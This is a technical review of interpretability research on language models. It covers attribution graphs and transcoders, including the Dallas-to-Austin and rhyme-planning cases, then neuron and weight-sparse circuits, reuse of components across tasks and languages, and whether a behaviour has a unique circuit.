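Here a_s is the activation of the source feature s, and w(s→t) sums over every path from s to the target feature t through the residual stream and the OV circuits of the attention heads. The target's value before its threshold is applied is the sum of its inputs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature promoting the word "Austin" receives 3 from a Texas feature, 2 from a feature for naming capitals and −0.5 from an error term. Its value before the threshold is 4.5, and the Texas feature contributes two thirds of that.

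An attribution graph shows these effects as edges. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the error terms and the possible outputs. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is to prune the graph. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute size of every input to a node and convert these sizes to shares that add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. If Dallas features provide half the input to a Texas feature, and that feature provides 60 per cent of the input to the answer, the path has a strength of 0.3. With all the shares in a table A, the total influence along paths of every length is

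B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity table. They keep the nodes responsible for about 80 per cent of the influence on the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold. The pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

To make an attribution graph readable, researchers group similar features by hand. In a prompt about a fictional "National Digital Analytics Group", three features responded to the word "Digital" in different contexts. The researchers combined them into one "supernode" because only the word's first letter mattered for the acronym. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate this step but found no method that could produce all the groupings they needed.

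The graph describes the adjusted stand-in, so conclusions drawn from it about the original model are hypotheses. To test them, researchers suppress or activate a supernode in the original model and check whether later features and the output change as predicted. They again hold the attention weights fixed. A direct effect of one feature on the next is then almost certain to appear, because the intervention relies on the same weights as the graph. Changes further along the path and in the model's output are more informative.

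### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used this method on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight production model at the time. They gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it correctly continued with "Austin". The model could have identified the state as Texas and then recalled its capital, or it could have memorised a similar sentence, with no intermediate step.

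In the graph, features for Dallas excited features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" excited a group that promotes the names of capitals. The Texas and capital-naming features both excited features that promote "Austin". Dallas also connected directly to Austin, so the graph contained a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

Lindsey and colleagues then suppressed one group of features at a time in the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and the ones that promote "Austin", but had little effect on the capital-naming group, and the model output other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the capital-naming group and left the Texas features largely unchanged. With the capital-naming group suppressed, the model's answers were no longer capitals.

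In the key test, the researchers first identified the model's features for California by running a second prompt that mentioned Oakland instead of Dallas. When they suppressed the Texas features on the Dallas prompt and activated the California ones, the model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

The swap is stronger evidence than the suppression experiments. Suppressing features might damage the model in a general way that happens to remove "Austin", but general damage would not produce the capital of the state that the researchers put in. The later step evidently uses the state it receives. Swaps to places other than US states also worked, although some required stronger activations. None of these experiments measures how much the two-step route and the shortcut each contribute to the model's usual answer.

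### Planning a rhyme

Researchers could have guessed the Texas step in advance and looked for it with a probe, but the rhyme case surprised Lindsey and colleagues. They asked Haiku to continue a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected it to improvise until the last word and then choose one that rhymed, since a language model produces one token at a time.

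In the graph, "rabbit" traced back to the line break before the second line. There, features for the sound of "it" activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features also contributed to the word "like" in the middle of the line, which sets up the comparison. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit".

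They also tested where the plan mattered by suppressing the two candidates and activating features for "green". The last word changed only when they did this at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the planning stage, and the model ended its line with the chosen word 70 per cent of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems studied. The model may not always plan, or the transcoder may lack features for some of the words.

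### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues report that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say even these capture only a small part of what the model does.

One reason is the error terms. The largest transcoder for Haiku had a reconstruction error of 21.7 per cent with an average of 235 features active per token, compared with 11.5 per cent and 88 features for the 18-layer model. These terms enter the graph with no explanation of their origin. In one prompt, a user scrambled the letters of a request for malware, and Haiku refused it. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so Ameisen and colleagues could not trace how the model had recognised the request.

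The features that the transcoder does capture may not interact as the graph shows. Ameisen and colleagues switched off every feature in the graphs of 20 prompts and measured the effects on later features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the graphs' predictions, where 1 would be perfect. They also applied the same disturbance to the adjusted stand-in and the original model. One layer later, the resulting changes in the two models pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

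The graphs also don't explain attention. Researchers hold the attention weights fixed, so a graph can show that information moved from one token to another but not why. In the Aunt Sally example, the graph shows only that the model outputs "Sally" because "Sally" occurred earlier. It leaves out the induction mechanism that Elhage and colleagues had already explained in much smaller models.

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, partly filled this gap. If the residual stream at each of two tokens is a sum of features, with activations f_i and directions v_i at one token and g_j and u_j at the other, the attention score between them splits into pairs:

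score = Σᵢ Σⱼ fᵢ gⱼ · vᵢᵀ W_QK uⱼ

plus terms for constants and errors. For Aunt Sally, the important heads looked for any name and, more specifically, for the name of an aunt or uncle. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle features from "Sally" within those heads, Haiku guessed generic names for aunts instead. The method explains individual scores, but not automatically why one token wins the competition for attention. It also has a cost. Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoders instead of transcoders, so the effects that pass through MLP layers are no longer linear.

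Graphs also omit inactive features, even when their inactivity matters. For example, Haiku has features for being unable to answer a question. These are active by default, but familiar names suppress them. Ameisen and colleagues found this by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin.

Finally, each graph holds for one prompt. The transcoder's fixed weights between features could in principle provide a general wiring diagram. But millions of features share the residual stream, so two features that are never active together may have a large weight between them. Ameisen and colleagues found these general diagrams hard to understand outside narrow tasks such as adding small numbers. Features can also be too specific to apply to other prompts. The researchers wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during", and no feature was active for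 all of them.

Other groups have since built their own versions of the method for open models, including Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B. According to the August 2025 joint review by Lindsey and colleagues, these versions reproduced many of the original findings, so the method does not depend on Anthropic's models or code.

### Transcoders that skip steps

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) argues that the training of cross-layer transcoders rewards them for leaving out intermediate steps. The researchers set the weights of a small network by hand so that they knew exactly how it worked. Its four inputs are each 1 or −1, and it computes

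(a XOR b) AND (c XOR d)

The first layer has four neurons, e to h, that detect differences within each pair. For instance, e = max(0, a − b − 1) is 1 if a = 1 and b = −1, and 0 otherwise. The second layer has one neuron, i = max(0, e + f + g + h − 1), which is 1 only if both pairs differ.

A cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers perfectly without using any features in the second layer. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table, in which four features each recognised one of the four inputs whose answer is "true" and wrote the answer directly into the second layer's output. A graph based on this transcoder would show a single step, but separate transcoders for each layer found the second step.

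The penalty favors this shortcut. Suppose a feature writes to four layers, with output weights of length 1 for each layer. The joined list of weights has a length of √(1 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 2, while four separate features would have a total length of 4. Once a feature is active, having it write to later layers adds little to the penalty, so the transcoder can reduce the penalty by moving work to early layers.

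The online write-up of the experiments reports signs of this in real models. In GPT-2 small, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, whereas separate transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma-2-2B, nearly all the influence on the output came from features in the first two layers when a cross-layer transcoder was used, but it was spread evenly across layers with separate transcoders.

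The two kinds of transcoder can also lead to different conclusions. Gemma completes a list of verbs in the MIT software licence with "sell". Separate transcoders revealed features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active for 11 of 20 new prompts with such lists and for none of 20 prompts without them, and suppressing them changed "sell" to "selling". The cross-layer transcoder had no matching features, and its graph made the completion look like pure memorisation. The researchers do not know which graph is right, because nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma.

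Readers of the write-up raised further doubts. One described the licence case as a single missed feature, and the researchers replied that their theory predicts missing features in middle layers. They prefer to fix the problem by penalising each layer's output weights separately. Another reader had tried something similar while training transcoders for Qwen 3 and saw little difference in how active features were spread across layers.

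Ameisen and colleagues had already warned that collapsing repeated steps could make a transcoder unfaithful, and Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread has since described toy problems in which transcoders diverge from the model's mechanism. The 2026 argument adds a reason to expect errors that hide intermediate steps. It casts more doubt on graphs that show no intermediate step than on the Texas case, where the researchers found one and confirmed it in the original model. But a collapsed two-step route would also appear as a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, so some of that shortcut may come from the transcoder.

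### Tracing the model's own neurons

If neurons are as legible as Cammarata believes, researchers may not need a transcoder. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced circuits through the MLP neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. They argue that earlier comparisons made neurons look worse than they are by using the MLP layer's output, which mixes the neurons' activations together. Circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than those made of layer outputs.

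They also improved how they estimate each neuron's importance. As in edge attribution patching, they multiply a change in activation by a slope. They produce the change by altering the prompt, for example from a plural subject to a singular one, and the slope is that of the model's preference for the correct verb form. However, they calculate the slope with the attention weights and other nonlinear factors held fixed, much as in an attribution graph. This takes one backward pass through the model, compared with ten for their previous method. They then keep the highest-scoring neurons and test the circuit in the original model by mean-ablating the rest.

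On four kinds of sentence that test subject-verb agreement, about 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's preference between verb forms almost perfectly, and ablating those neurons nearly eliminated that preference. The circuits were about as small as ones made from sparse-autoencoder features. Their connections were less compact, with about 100,000 edges needed to recover more than 80 per cent of the preference.

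Arora and colleagues also repeated the Texas experiment on the chat version of Llama. Their method picked out 257 neurons, from which they selected 23 with especially meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Haiku. Changing the activations of five of the groups changed the model's answer as expected, but changing those of the group for the word "state" did not. A single neuron in the capital-naming group could switch the answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 similar questions.

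Tracing circuits through neurons requires no trained dictionary and adds no reconstruction error, because the neurons already exist in the model. Ameisen and colleagues had found that transcoders did much better than neurons in their tests, but they selected neurons by how active they were. Arora and colleagues object that this differs from selecting neurons by their effect on the output. The disagreement is partly about that choice, so a fair comparison would use the same selection method for transcoders and neurons.

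The approach shares some limits with attribution graphs. It does not explain why attention heads attend where they do, and Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Choosing 23 out of 257 makes the Texas circuit look tidier than the full result.

### Training networks with few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) changed the network instead of the method for interpreting it. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest values in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Having so few connections makes it hard for a model to spread a concept over many neurons.

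The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a piece of text in the code should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they used a method like Edge Pruning, but with trained switches on nodes instead of edges, to find the smallest circuit that could still do the task. They mean-ablated everything outside the circuit. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted code equally well.

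The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. One neuron in the first MLP layer is active at any opening quotation mark. Another has a positive activation for a double mark and a negative one for a single mark. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the text, where that signal determines the closing mark. Ablating everything outside the circuit preserved the behaviour, while ablating only the circuit severely damaged it.

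Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens, and a second head compares that average with a cut-off to detect a nested list. The average falls as the list gets longer, so the circuit may mistake a long nested list for a flat one. With a cut-off of 0.15, for example, two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, which correctly indicates a nested list, but two in 40 tokens give only 0.05. Gao and colleagues found that long nested lists did cause this error in the complete model, and in similarly capable ordinary models too. This is good evidence for the circuit, because it predicted failures on inputs that the researchers had not used to find it.

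Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues also had difficulty keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they do not expect the method to produce frontier models. As a possible way around these limits, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they edited the quotation-mark signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the ordinary model, the ordinary model became much more likely to choose the other mark. They describe these results as preliminary.

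In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with simple English sentences. Sparse models again tended to have smaller circuits, but the search for the smallest circuit could find ones that the model did not use. Drori searched for a circuit that followed a nonsense rule, continuing a sentence with a male name with "is" and one with a female name with "when". A circuit of about 30 nodes followed the rule more than 95 per cent of the time, although the model had never learned it. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes.

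Another test used sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", where the next word should be "him". In the sentences Drori used to find the circuits, the two people always had different genders. A circuit could therefore succeed by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. These rules give different answers if both people have the same gender. The full model gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent in such cases, but many of the 77 circuits that had passed the original test gave it almost none.

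Drori used zero ablation, which produced smaller circuits than Gao and colleagues' mean ablation, but suspects mean ablation may be more faithful. A commenter on the post suggested that circuits made of ordinary neurons may have the same problem, because when a researcher can remove thousands of parts, the resulting errors may happen to cancel out. Nobody has confirmed this. Arora and colleagues choose neurons by their estimated importance instead of training switches to get the right answer, which leaves less room for such cancellation.

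Drori's results count against the search for circuits but do not settle whether sparse training itself is useful. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits for particular tasks. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers can be explained individually, far more than in ordinary transformers.

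## Reuse: one sub-computation serving several tasks

Each circuit described so far explains a single task, or even a single prompt. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) point out that if a model used separate components for every task, a full set of circuits would be no easier to understand than the model itself. Reuse also matters for learned abstractions, because a variable that tracks what many inputs have in common should be useful in more than one task.

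### Component, signal and operation

A model reuses a sub-computation if the same component receives the same kind of signal and performs the same operation on it in different tasks. Researchers often count only the components that two circuits share, but a shared component can receive a different kind of signal or perform a different operation in each task.

*Successor Heads* (2023) found an attention head that continues ordered sequences, such as from "First" to "Second", and also promotes acronyms of words in the prompt. Such heads may be the norm, since *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) estimates that about 90 per cent of the heads in GPT-2 small do at least two different tasks. *Beyond Components* (2025) separates a single head into directions that carry independent computations, so even one task may use a head in several ways.

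The signal can change while the head and its operation stay the same. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, studied one of GPT-2's name movers, the heads that copy the correct name in the indirect-object task. When a sentence introduces "Jack and Kelly" and the answer is "Kelly", several earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item of a pair, and the name mover uses that mark. When the answer is the name that comes first, the mark would point to the wrong person, and the name mover relies on more general cues about sentence structure. (A language model wrote these descriptions of the signals, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive.)

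Different components can also do the same job. In *Same Task, Different Circuits*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) asked three vision-language models the same questions, such as how many bananas there are, about pictures and equivalent texts. On average, the picture and text circuits shared only 18 per cent of their components. Yet the researchers could swap the parts that process the question, or the parts that produce the answer, between the two circuits with little loss of performance, whereas swapping the parts that process the picture or text itself hurt performance badly.

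### From names to colours

Merullo and colleagues compared the indirect-object task with a coloured-objects task in GPT-2 Medium. A typical prompt for the second task lists a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and the model must give the pencil's colour. The two tasks look different, but the model could solve both by detecting a repeated word and using it to decide which other word to copy.

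The two circuits contain 32 heads in total, and 25 of them (78 per cent) belong to both. The shared heads detect the repetition and copy the answer. The circuits differ mainly in how they select what to copy. In the names task, three inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name. In the colours task, three "content gatherer" heads direct the mover heads to the object the question is about. The remaining unshared head is a negative mover, which lowers the score of whatever it attends to and matters only in the names task.

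The inhibition heads were also active in the colours task, but they attended to right and wrong colours alike. The model always answered with one of the three listed colours, but was right only 49.6 per cent of the time. Merullo and colleagues suspected that these heads were performing the right operation with the wrong signal. When they forced the inhibition heads and the negative mover to split their attention equally between the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent, with no new mistakes.

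This intervention tests the explanation but is not a practical repair, since the researchers had to know the answer to pick out the wrong colours. Pointing the negative mover at the wrong colours also comes close to editing the output directly, so the inhibition heads provide better evidence. Changing them alone raised accuracy to 81.5 per cent and made the mover heads attend less to the wrong colours, as expected from the names circuit. The inhibition heads can therefore serve both tasks, although the unmodified model does not use them well in the colour task.

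In larger models, the two tasks have fewer individual heads in common. Merullo and colleagues compared the ten heads with the largest direct effect on the answer in each task. The tasks shared five of these heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Even so, five of the top ten heads for the names task in GPT-2 XL played the same kind of role in the colours task, though other heads had larger effects there.

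### One adder for months, hours and numbers

The most complete case of reuse is in arithmetic. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, and later layers convert 14 to February. It does this even though it represents the months in a circle and might have found the answer by moving around that circle.

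The same 28 neurons perform most of one MLP layer's computation for addition problems involving months, weekdays, hours and ordinary numbers. Different groups of these neurons track the sum's remainder after division by 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. Each neuron responds to the numbers regardless of the subject, so one that tracks remainders after division by 10 responds the same way to "seven hours after 06:00" and "seven months after June".

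Feucht and colleagues tested whether the tasks could exchange their intermediate results. When they patched activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model answered "February". Such patches worked about as often as the model answers month questions correctly on its own. Patching from months into ordinary sums produced the expected number in more than 60 per cent of cases, counting answers that were 100 too high, such as 114 for 14. The model never answered these sums with a month. The patched activations also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September.

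Switching off the 28 neurons reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95 to 24 per cent, whereas switching off all the other neurons in the layer reduced it only to 86 per cent. But the signals differ slightly between tasks. Each neuron in Llama multiplies two weighted sums of its inputs. In questions about months, weekdays and hours, about 17 of the 28 neurons take the starting point from one weighted sum and the number of steps from the other, whereas in ordinary addition both weighted sums depend on both numbers.

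Lindsey and colleagues found a similar case in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One feature responds to adding a number that ends in 6 to one that ends in 9. It is active in plain sums and in tables of costs, astronomical measurements and academic citations. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model can compute the year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for adding two numbers that end in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

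In *Artificial Unintelligence?*, Desai and Pendharkar (2026) searched a different model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for the neurons behind each of seven cyclic tasks, including months, weekdays and musical notes. For a typical pair of circuits, only about 12 per cent of the neurons in either circuit were in both. They then switched off one task's neurons while the model did another task, and put in activations from the first task. Putting in these activations restored much more of the lost performance when both tasks required the same step, such as moving two places forward, than when the steps differed.

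A low count of shared neurons may underestimate reuse. Desai and Pendharkar counted only cases in which switching off the first task's neurons measurably affected the second task. Those neurons were evidently already involved in the second task, even where the search had left them out of its circuit. The result therefore may not show that circuits with different neurons can stand in for one another.

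### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Translation is a stricter test, because two prompts can mean the same thing without sharing any words. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In their attribution graphs, features near the input and output depended on the language, while features in between represented smallness, opposites and largeness in all three.

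They changed each part of the computation separately:

- **Operation:** replacing the features for antonyms with features for synonyms, taken from an English prompt, produced a synonym of "small" in the language of each prompt.
- **Operand:** replacing the features for smallness with English-derived features for heat produced the opposite of "hot", again in the right language.
- **Language:** replacing the features that detect the prompt's language changed the language of the answer but not its meaning.

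These swaps are good evidence that the model uses the same intermediate variables in all three languages, although the synonym features had to be about four times as active as in their original prompt before the answer changed. The circuits also differed more than the simplified diagrams show. Of 27 multilingual features, 20 were active for all three prompts, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in all three pruned graphs.

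To see how general this is, Lindsey and colleagues compared the features active on paragraphs and on their translations, using unrelated paragraphs as a baseline. Languages shared the most features in the middle layers. Haiku had more overlap than a smaller model, especially between languages with different scripts. Later, researchers at Anthropic noticed that the overlap grew with the length of the text, which could have meant that irrelevant features were piling up. To check, they compared single sentences. Translated sentences overlapped more at the end of a paragraph than at the start, while unrelated sentences overlapped less. This suggests that the model builds a fuller representation of the meaning as it processes more of the text.

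Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, found the same pattern in small models they had trained themselves. They scored each feature by

H = −Σ p_l log p_l

where p_l is the share of the feature's activity that falls in language l. They rescaled H so that a feature active in one language scores 0 and one equally active in all five languages scores 1. In 12-layer models, the average score was low in the early layers, high in the middle and lower again near the output. A model trained on French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English, had the same profile, so the shared layers do not depend on translating everything into English. English can still have a special role. In Haiku, the multilingual features for largeness promote English words more directly than French or Chinese ones.

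### Eyes in prose, code and ASCII art

In October 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported features that respond to the same object in different formats. One feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku was active for descriptions of eyes in several languages and for the eyes of faces drawn in ASCII art (pictures made of typed characters) and SVG (code that draws pictures from shapes). The researchers had removed any comments that might have revealed what the drawings showed.

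The feature depends on context. An "@" activates it only if earlier lines have started to draw a head, and the circle for an eye in SVG code activates it only after the outline of the face. When the researchers moved the eyes ahead of the face in the code, the feature was no longer active. In a person's SVG drawing of a dog, the code for the nose came before the code for the eyes, and no nose feature was active until the researchers moved the nose after the eyes. Such features therefore respond to more than a particular symbol, but they do not simply track what the finished picture shows.

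Some features also affect what the model draws. Suppressing one that promotes the word "smile" in ordinary text made Claude Sonnet 4.5 draw a frowning face, in both SVG and ASCII. The researchers asked readers to treat these findings like preliminary results at a lab meeting, and they had not traced how the features become active. The model may use different procedures to recognise eyes in code and in prose, with both activating the same feature. In that case, the tasks would share a feature without sharing the computation that produces it.

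### Shared heads with language-specific signals

The evidence for reuse across languages is more mixed for attention heads. In *The Same But Different*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested the indirect-object task in English and Chinese on the multilingual model BLOOM-560M, and found that largely the same heads played the same roles in both languages. Franco and colleagues extended the comparison to English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, mainly in mGPT. They confirmed that many heads are shared across the languages, and also examined the signals that determine where those heads attend.

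Their method splits a head's query-key matrix into separate channels, each with one direction for the query and one for the key. It then removes earlier components' contributions to these channels, starting with the most influential, until the head no longer attends to a given token. The removed contributions are the signals. Two circuits match fully only if they have the same connections and use the same channels.

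Two circuits can connect the same heads but share few of the signals that pass between them. Suppose an English and a French circuit have the same ten connections between heads, but only four of those connections use the same channel in both languages. The overlap between heads is 100 per cent. If each combination of connection and channel counts as one signal, the circuits have 16 different signals between them and share four, so the overlap between signals is 25 per cent.

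In mGPT, the circuits grouped first by the order of the names in the sentence, regardless of language, and then by language within those groups, so some signals are common to several languages and others are specific to one. Spanish and Portuguese circuits mixed the most. Circuits also tended to be farther apart on average when the two languages were more distantly related (r = 0.88), but four languages give only six pairs to compare.

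These results limit what we can infer from shared heads, but they do not contradict the findings on Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues looked mainly at features produced by MLP layers and held attention fixed, while Franco and colleagues looked at what directs attention. The models also differ greatly in size, and Lindsey and colleagues found more multilingual features in Haiku than in the smaller model they compared it with. Nobody has yet applied both methods to the same model and prompts.

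### How much overlap to expect anyway

An overlap figure means little without a baseline. GPT-2 Medium has 384 attention heads. If Merullo and colleagues' two circuits, with 29 and 28 heads, were random selections, they would have about 29 × 28 / 384 ≈ 2 heads in common, far fewer than the 25 observed. Nikankin and colleagues build this correction into their score:

corrected overlap = (observed − random) / (1 − random)

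Here "random" is the overlap between random circuits of the same sizes. A score of 0 means no more overlap than chance, and 1 means identical circuits.

Chance is too low a baseline, however, because some components matter for almost every task. If only 50 of the 384 heads had much effect, and each circuit were a random selection from those 50, the expected number of shared heads would rise from 2 to about 16. Comparing unrelated tasks helps correct for this. In BLOOM, the correlation between how often heads were important in the English and Chinese names tasks was 0.72, but it was still 0.48 between the English names task and an unrelated English task about verb tenses. Zhang and colleagues suspected that some heads are important in a wide range of tasks.

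Merullo and colleagues also checked two less similar tasks, choosing a plausible end date for an event and naming a country's capital. At most a quarter of the components in either task's circuit also appeared in the names or colours circuit. But this comparison is uneven, because the circuits for dates and capitals include MLP layers, which the search for the other two circuits did not cover.

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) switched off each task's circuit and measured the damage to that task and to the others, using six tasks and five models. For circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers, switching off a task's own circuit reduced its accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off another task's circuit. These circuits did matter, since removing random sets of components of the same size usually did less harm, but they mattered about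 equally for tasks as different as addition and school science questions. With a different search method, the difference between switching off a task's own circuit and another task's was 5.4 points.

In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were MLP layers and three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text. The choice of search method affected the circuits more than the task did. Circuits that two methods found for the same task overlapped by 23 per cent on average, while circuits that one of those methods found for different tasks overlapped by 56 per cent.

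Circuits made of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks. Switching off a task's own neurons reduced performance on that task by 27 to 29 percentage points more than switching off another task's neurons did. But these circuits varied from one example to the next, and the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples made up only about 4 per cent of a typical example's circuit.

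Li and Subramani argue that earlier studies, including Merullo and colleagues', did not distinguish a shared algorithm from parts that every task needs. This criticism applies to the 78 per cent figure, but less to the repair experiment. If the inhibition heads were only generally important, we would not expect redirecting them to make the mover heads attend less to the wrong colours. Tasks may also share only their last step. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) notes that when two tasks both end in "yes" or "no", the heads they share may be weighing evidence or merely producing the answer. The names and colours tasks both end with copying a word, so their shared mover heads alone would not show that the model chooses the word in the same way in both.

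Researchers can also run one task's circuit on another task. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) did this with models trained on protein sequences. A circuit found for approximate repeats also handled exact repeats, with a faithfulness above 1, meaning it did at least as well as the full model. This tests whether the circuit can do the second task, but a circuit made up of generally useful parts might also pass.

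A component that every task needs may be too general to count as a learned abstraction. An abstraction ignores many differences between inputs, but it must still distinguish some inputs from others. Haiku's antonym features work in three languages, and replacing them with synonym features changes the answer from an antonym to a synonym. A head that mostly attends to the start of the text, whatever the task, does not appear to make such a distinction. Mover heads are harder to classify, because they copy whatever other heads direct them to and have no subject matter of their own. Li and Subramani suggest that such general procedures may partly explain why models can handle new tasks. If so, they deserve study even if they reveal little about any one task.

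## Whether a behaviour has only one circuit

Li and Subramani's search methods often found quite different circuits for the same task. One of the methods may have been worse, but both circuits could also be right if the model contains more than one subgraph that can do the task.

Circuit researchers have mostly assumed that a behaviour has only one circuit. Wang and colleagues said they aimed to find the subgraph responsible for completing the names task. Benchmarks score search methods on whether they recover a circuit that engineers planted in a network, or on whether they find the smallest circuit that still works. Chen and colleagues use the name Functional Anisotropy Hypothesis for the assumption that each of a model's functions has a unique, or nearly unique, internal mechanism.

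Testing whether a behaviour has only one circuit requires distinguishing sufficiency, necessity and uniqueness. A circuit is sufficient if it does the task with the rest of the model switched off, necessary if the model fails without it, and unique if no other circuit passes the same tests.

A circuit can be sufficient and necessary without being unique. Suppose five neurons each add 1 to a total when the right answer is "yes", and the network outputs "yes" if the total reaches 3. Neurons 1, 2 and 3 are sufficient because they bring the total to 3. They are also necessary as a group, because the other two neurons reach only 2. Any other three neurons would pass both tests too, so a researcher who tested only the first three might wrongly conclude that they are the mechanism. There are ten such sets, and two of them may share only one neuron, but one short description covers them all: the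 network outputs "yes" when at least three of the five neurons add 1.

### Two subgraphs for the names task

Chen and colleagues looked for rival subgraphs in GPT-2, mainly on the task of choosing between Mary and John. Like Edge Pruning, their search gives every edge a trainable switch. It sets the edges it leaves out to zero. (They call a subgraph that still does the task a "sheaf".)

After finding one subgraph, R, they searched again with an extra penalty for reusing its edges. If N is the number of edges in the model and p_e is the probability that edge e is switched on, the loss is

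L = L_task + λ_c L_complete + (λ_s / N) Σ p_e + (λ_o / N) Σ_{e in R} p_e

L_task favours subgraphs that give right answers, and L_complete favours subgraphs whose removal breaks the task. The third term penalises every edge, and the last adds a further penalty for edges in R. The second search therefore reuses an edge from R only if its benefit outweighs the larger penalty.

This produced two subgraphs that always favoured the correct name:

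| | Subgraph A | Subgraph B |
|---|---|---|
| Number of edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy on its own | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. Of the 2,351 edges that belong to A or B, 96 (4.1 per cent) belong to both. That is about twice the number that two random selections of these sizes would share (about 46), even though the search penalised sharing. Chen and colleagues nevertheless describe the overlap as close to chance. On eight other standard tests, mostly of grammatical agreement, the pairs of subgraphs overlapped by 5 to 11 per cent, and every subgraph was at least 91 per cent accurate.

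In the bottom row of the table, removing A leaves 1,193 of B's 1,289 edges in place. B does the task perfectly on its own, yet the model without A does no better than guessing. Either both subgraphs depend on some of the 96 edges they share, or the edges outside both subgraphs push the model towards the wrong name once A is removed.

### Eleven edges, then three

Chen and colleagues then repeated the search 20 times. The resulting subgraphs had about 930 edges each and 7,382 distinct edges in total, of which only 11 (0.15 per cent) appeared in all 20. Chen and colleagues take this as evidence that the searches do not converge on a common core.

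However, the 11 edges scored over 90 per cent on their own. Twenty random selections of this size would almost certainly have no edge in common, so chance does not explain the 11. Circuits from different runs can therefore have a low percentage of overlap and still share a small core that accounts for most of the score, while hundreds of other edges vary from run to run.

From the 11 edges, Chen and colleagues picked out three that reached 86.7 per cent. These edges form a chain that runs from the input to the first MLP layer, then to the values of one attention head, and then to the output. Wang and colleagues had classed this head, number 7 in layer 10 (counting from zero), as a negative name mover. In the full model, it lowers the score of the correct name.

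An attention head that works against the right answer can still produce it when the rest of the model is switched off. None of the three edges feeds the head's queries or keys, so it should attend equally to every token. If it lowers the score of each name it attends to, it lowers "John" twice and "Mary" once, which leaves "Mary" with the higher score. On this reading, the three edges only count how often each name appears, which is not how the full model uses the head.

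Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" could test this reading. Both names then occur twice, so a subgraph that counts names should do little better than chance. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, the full model still chose correctly in about three quarters of such cases.

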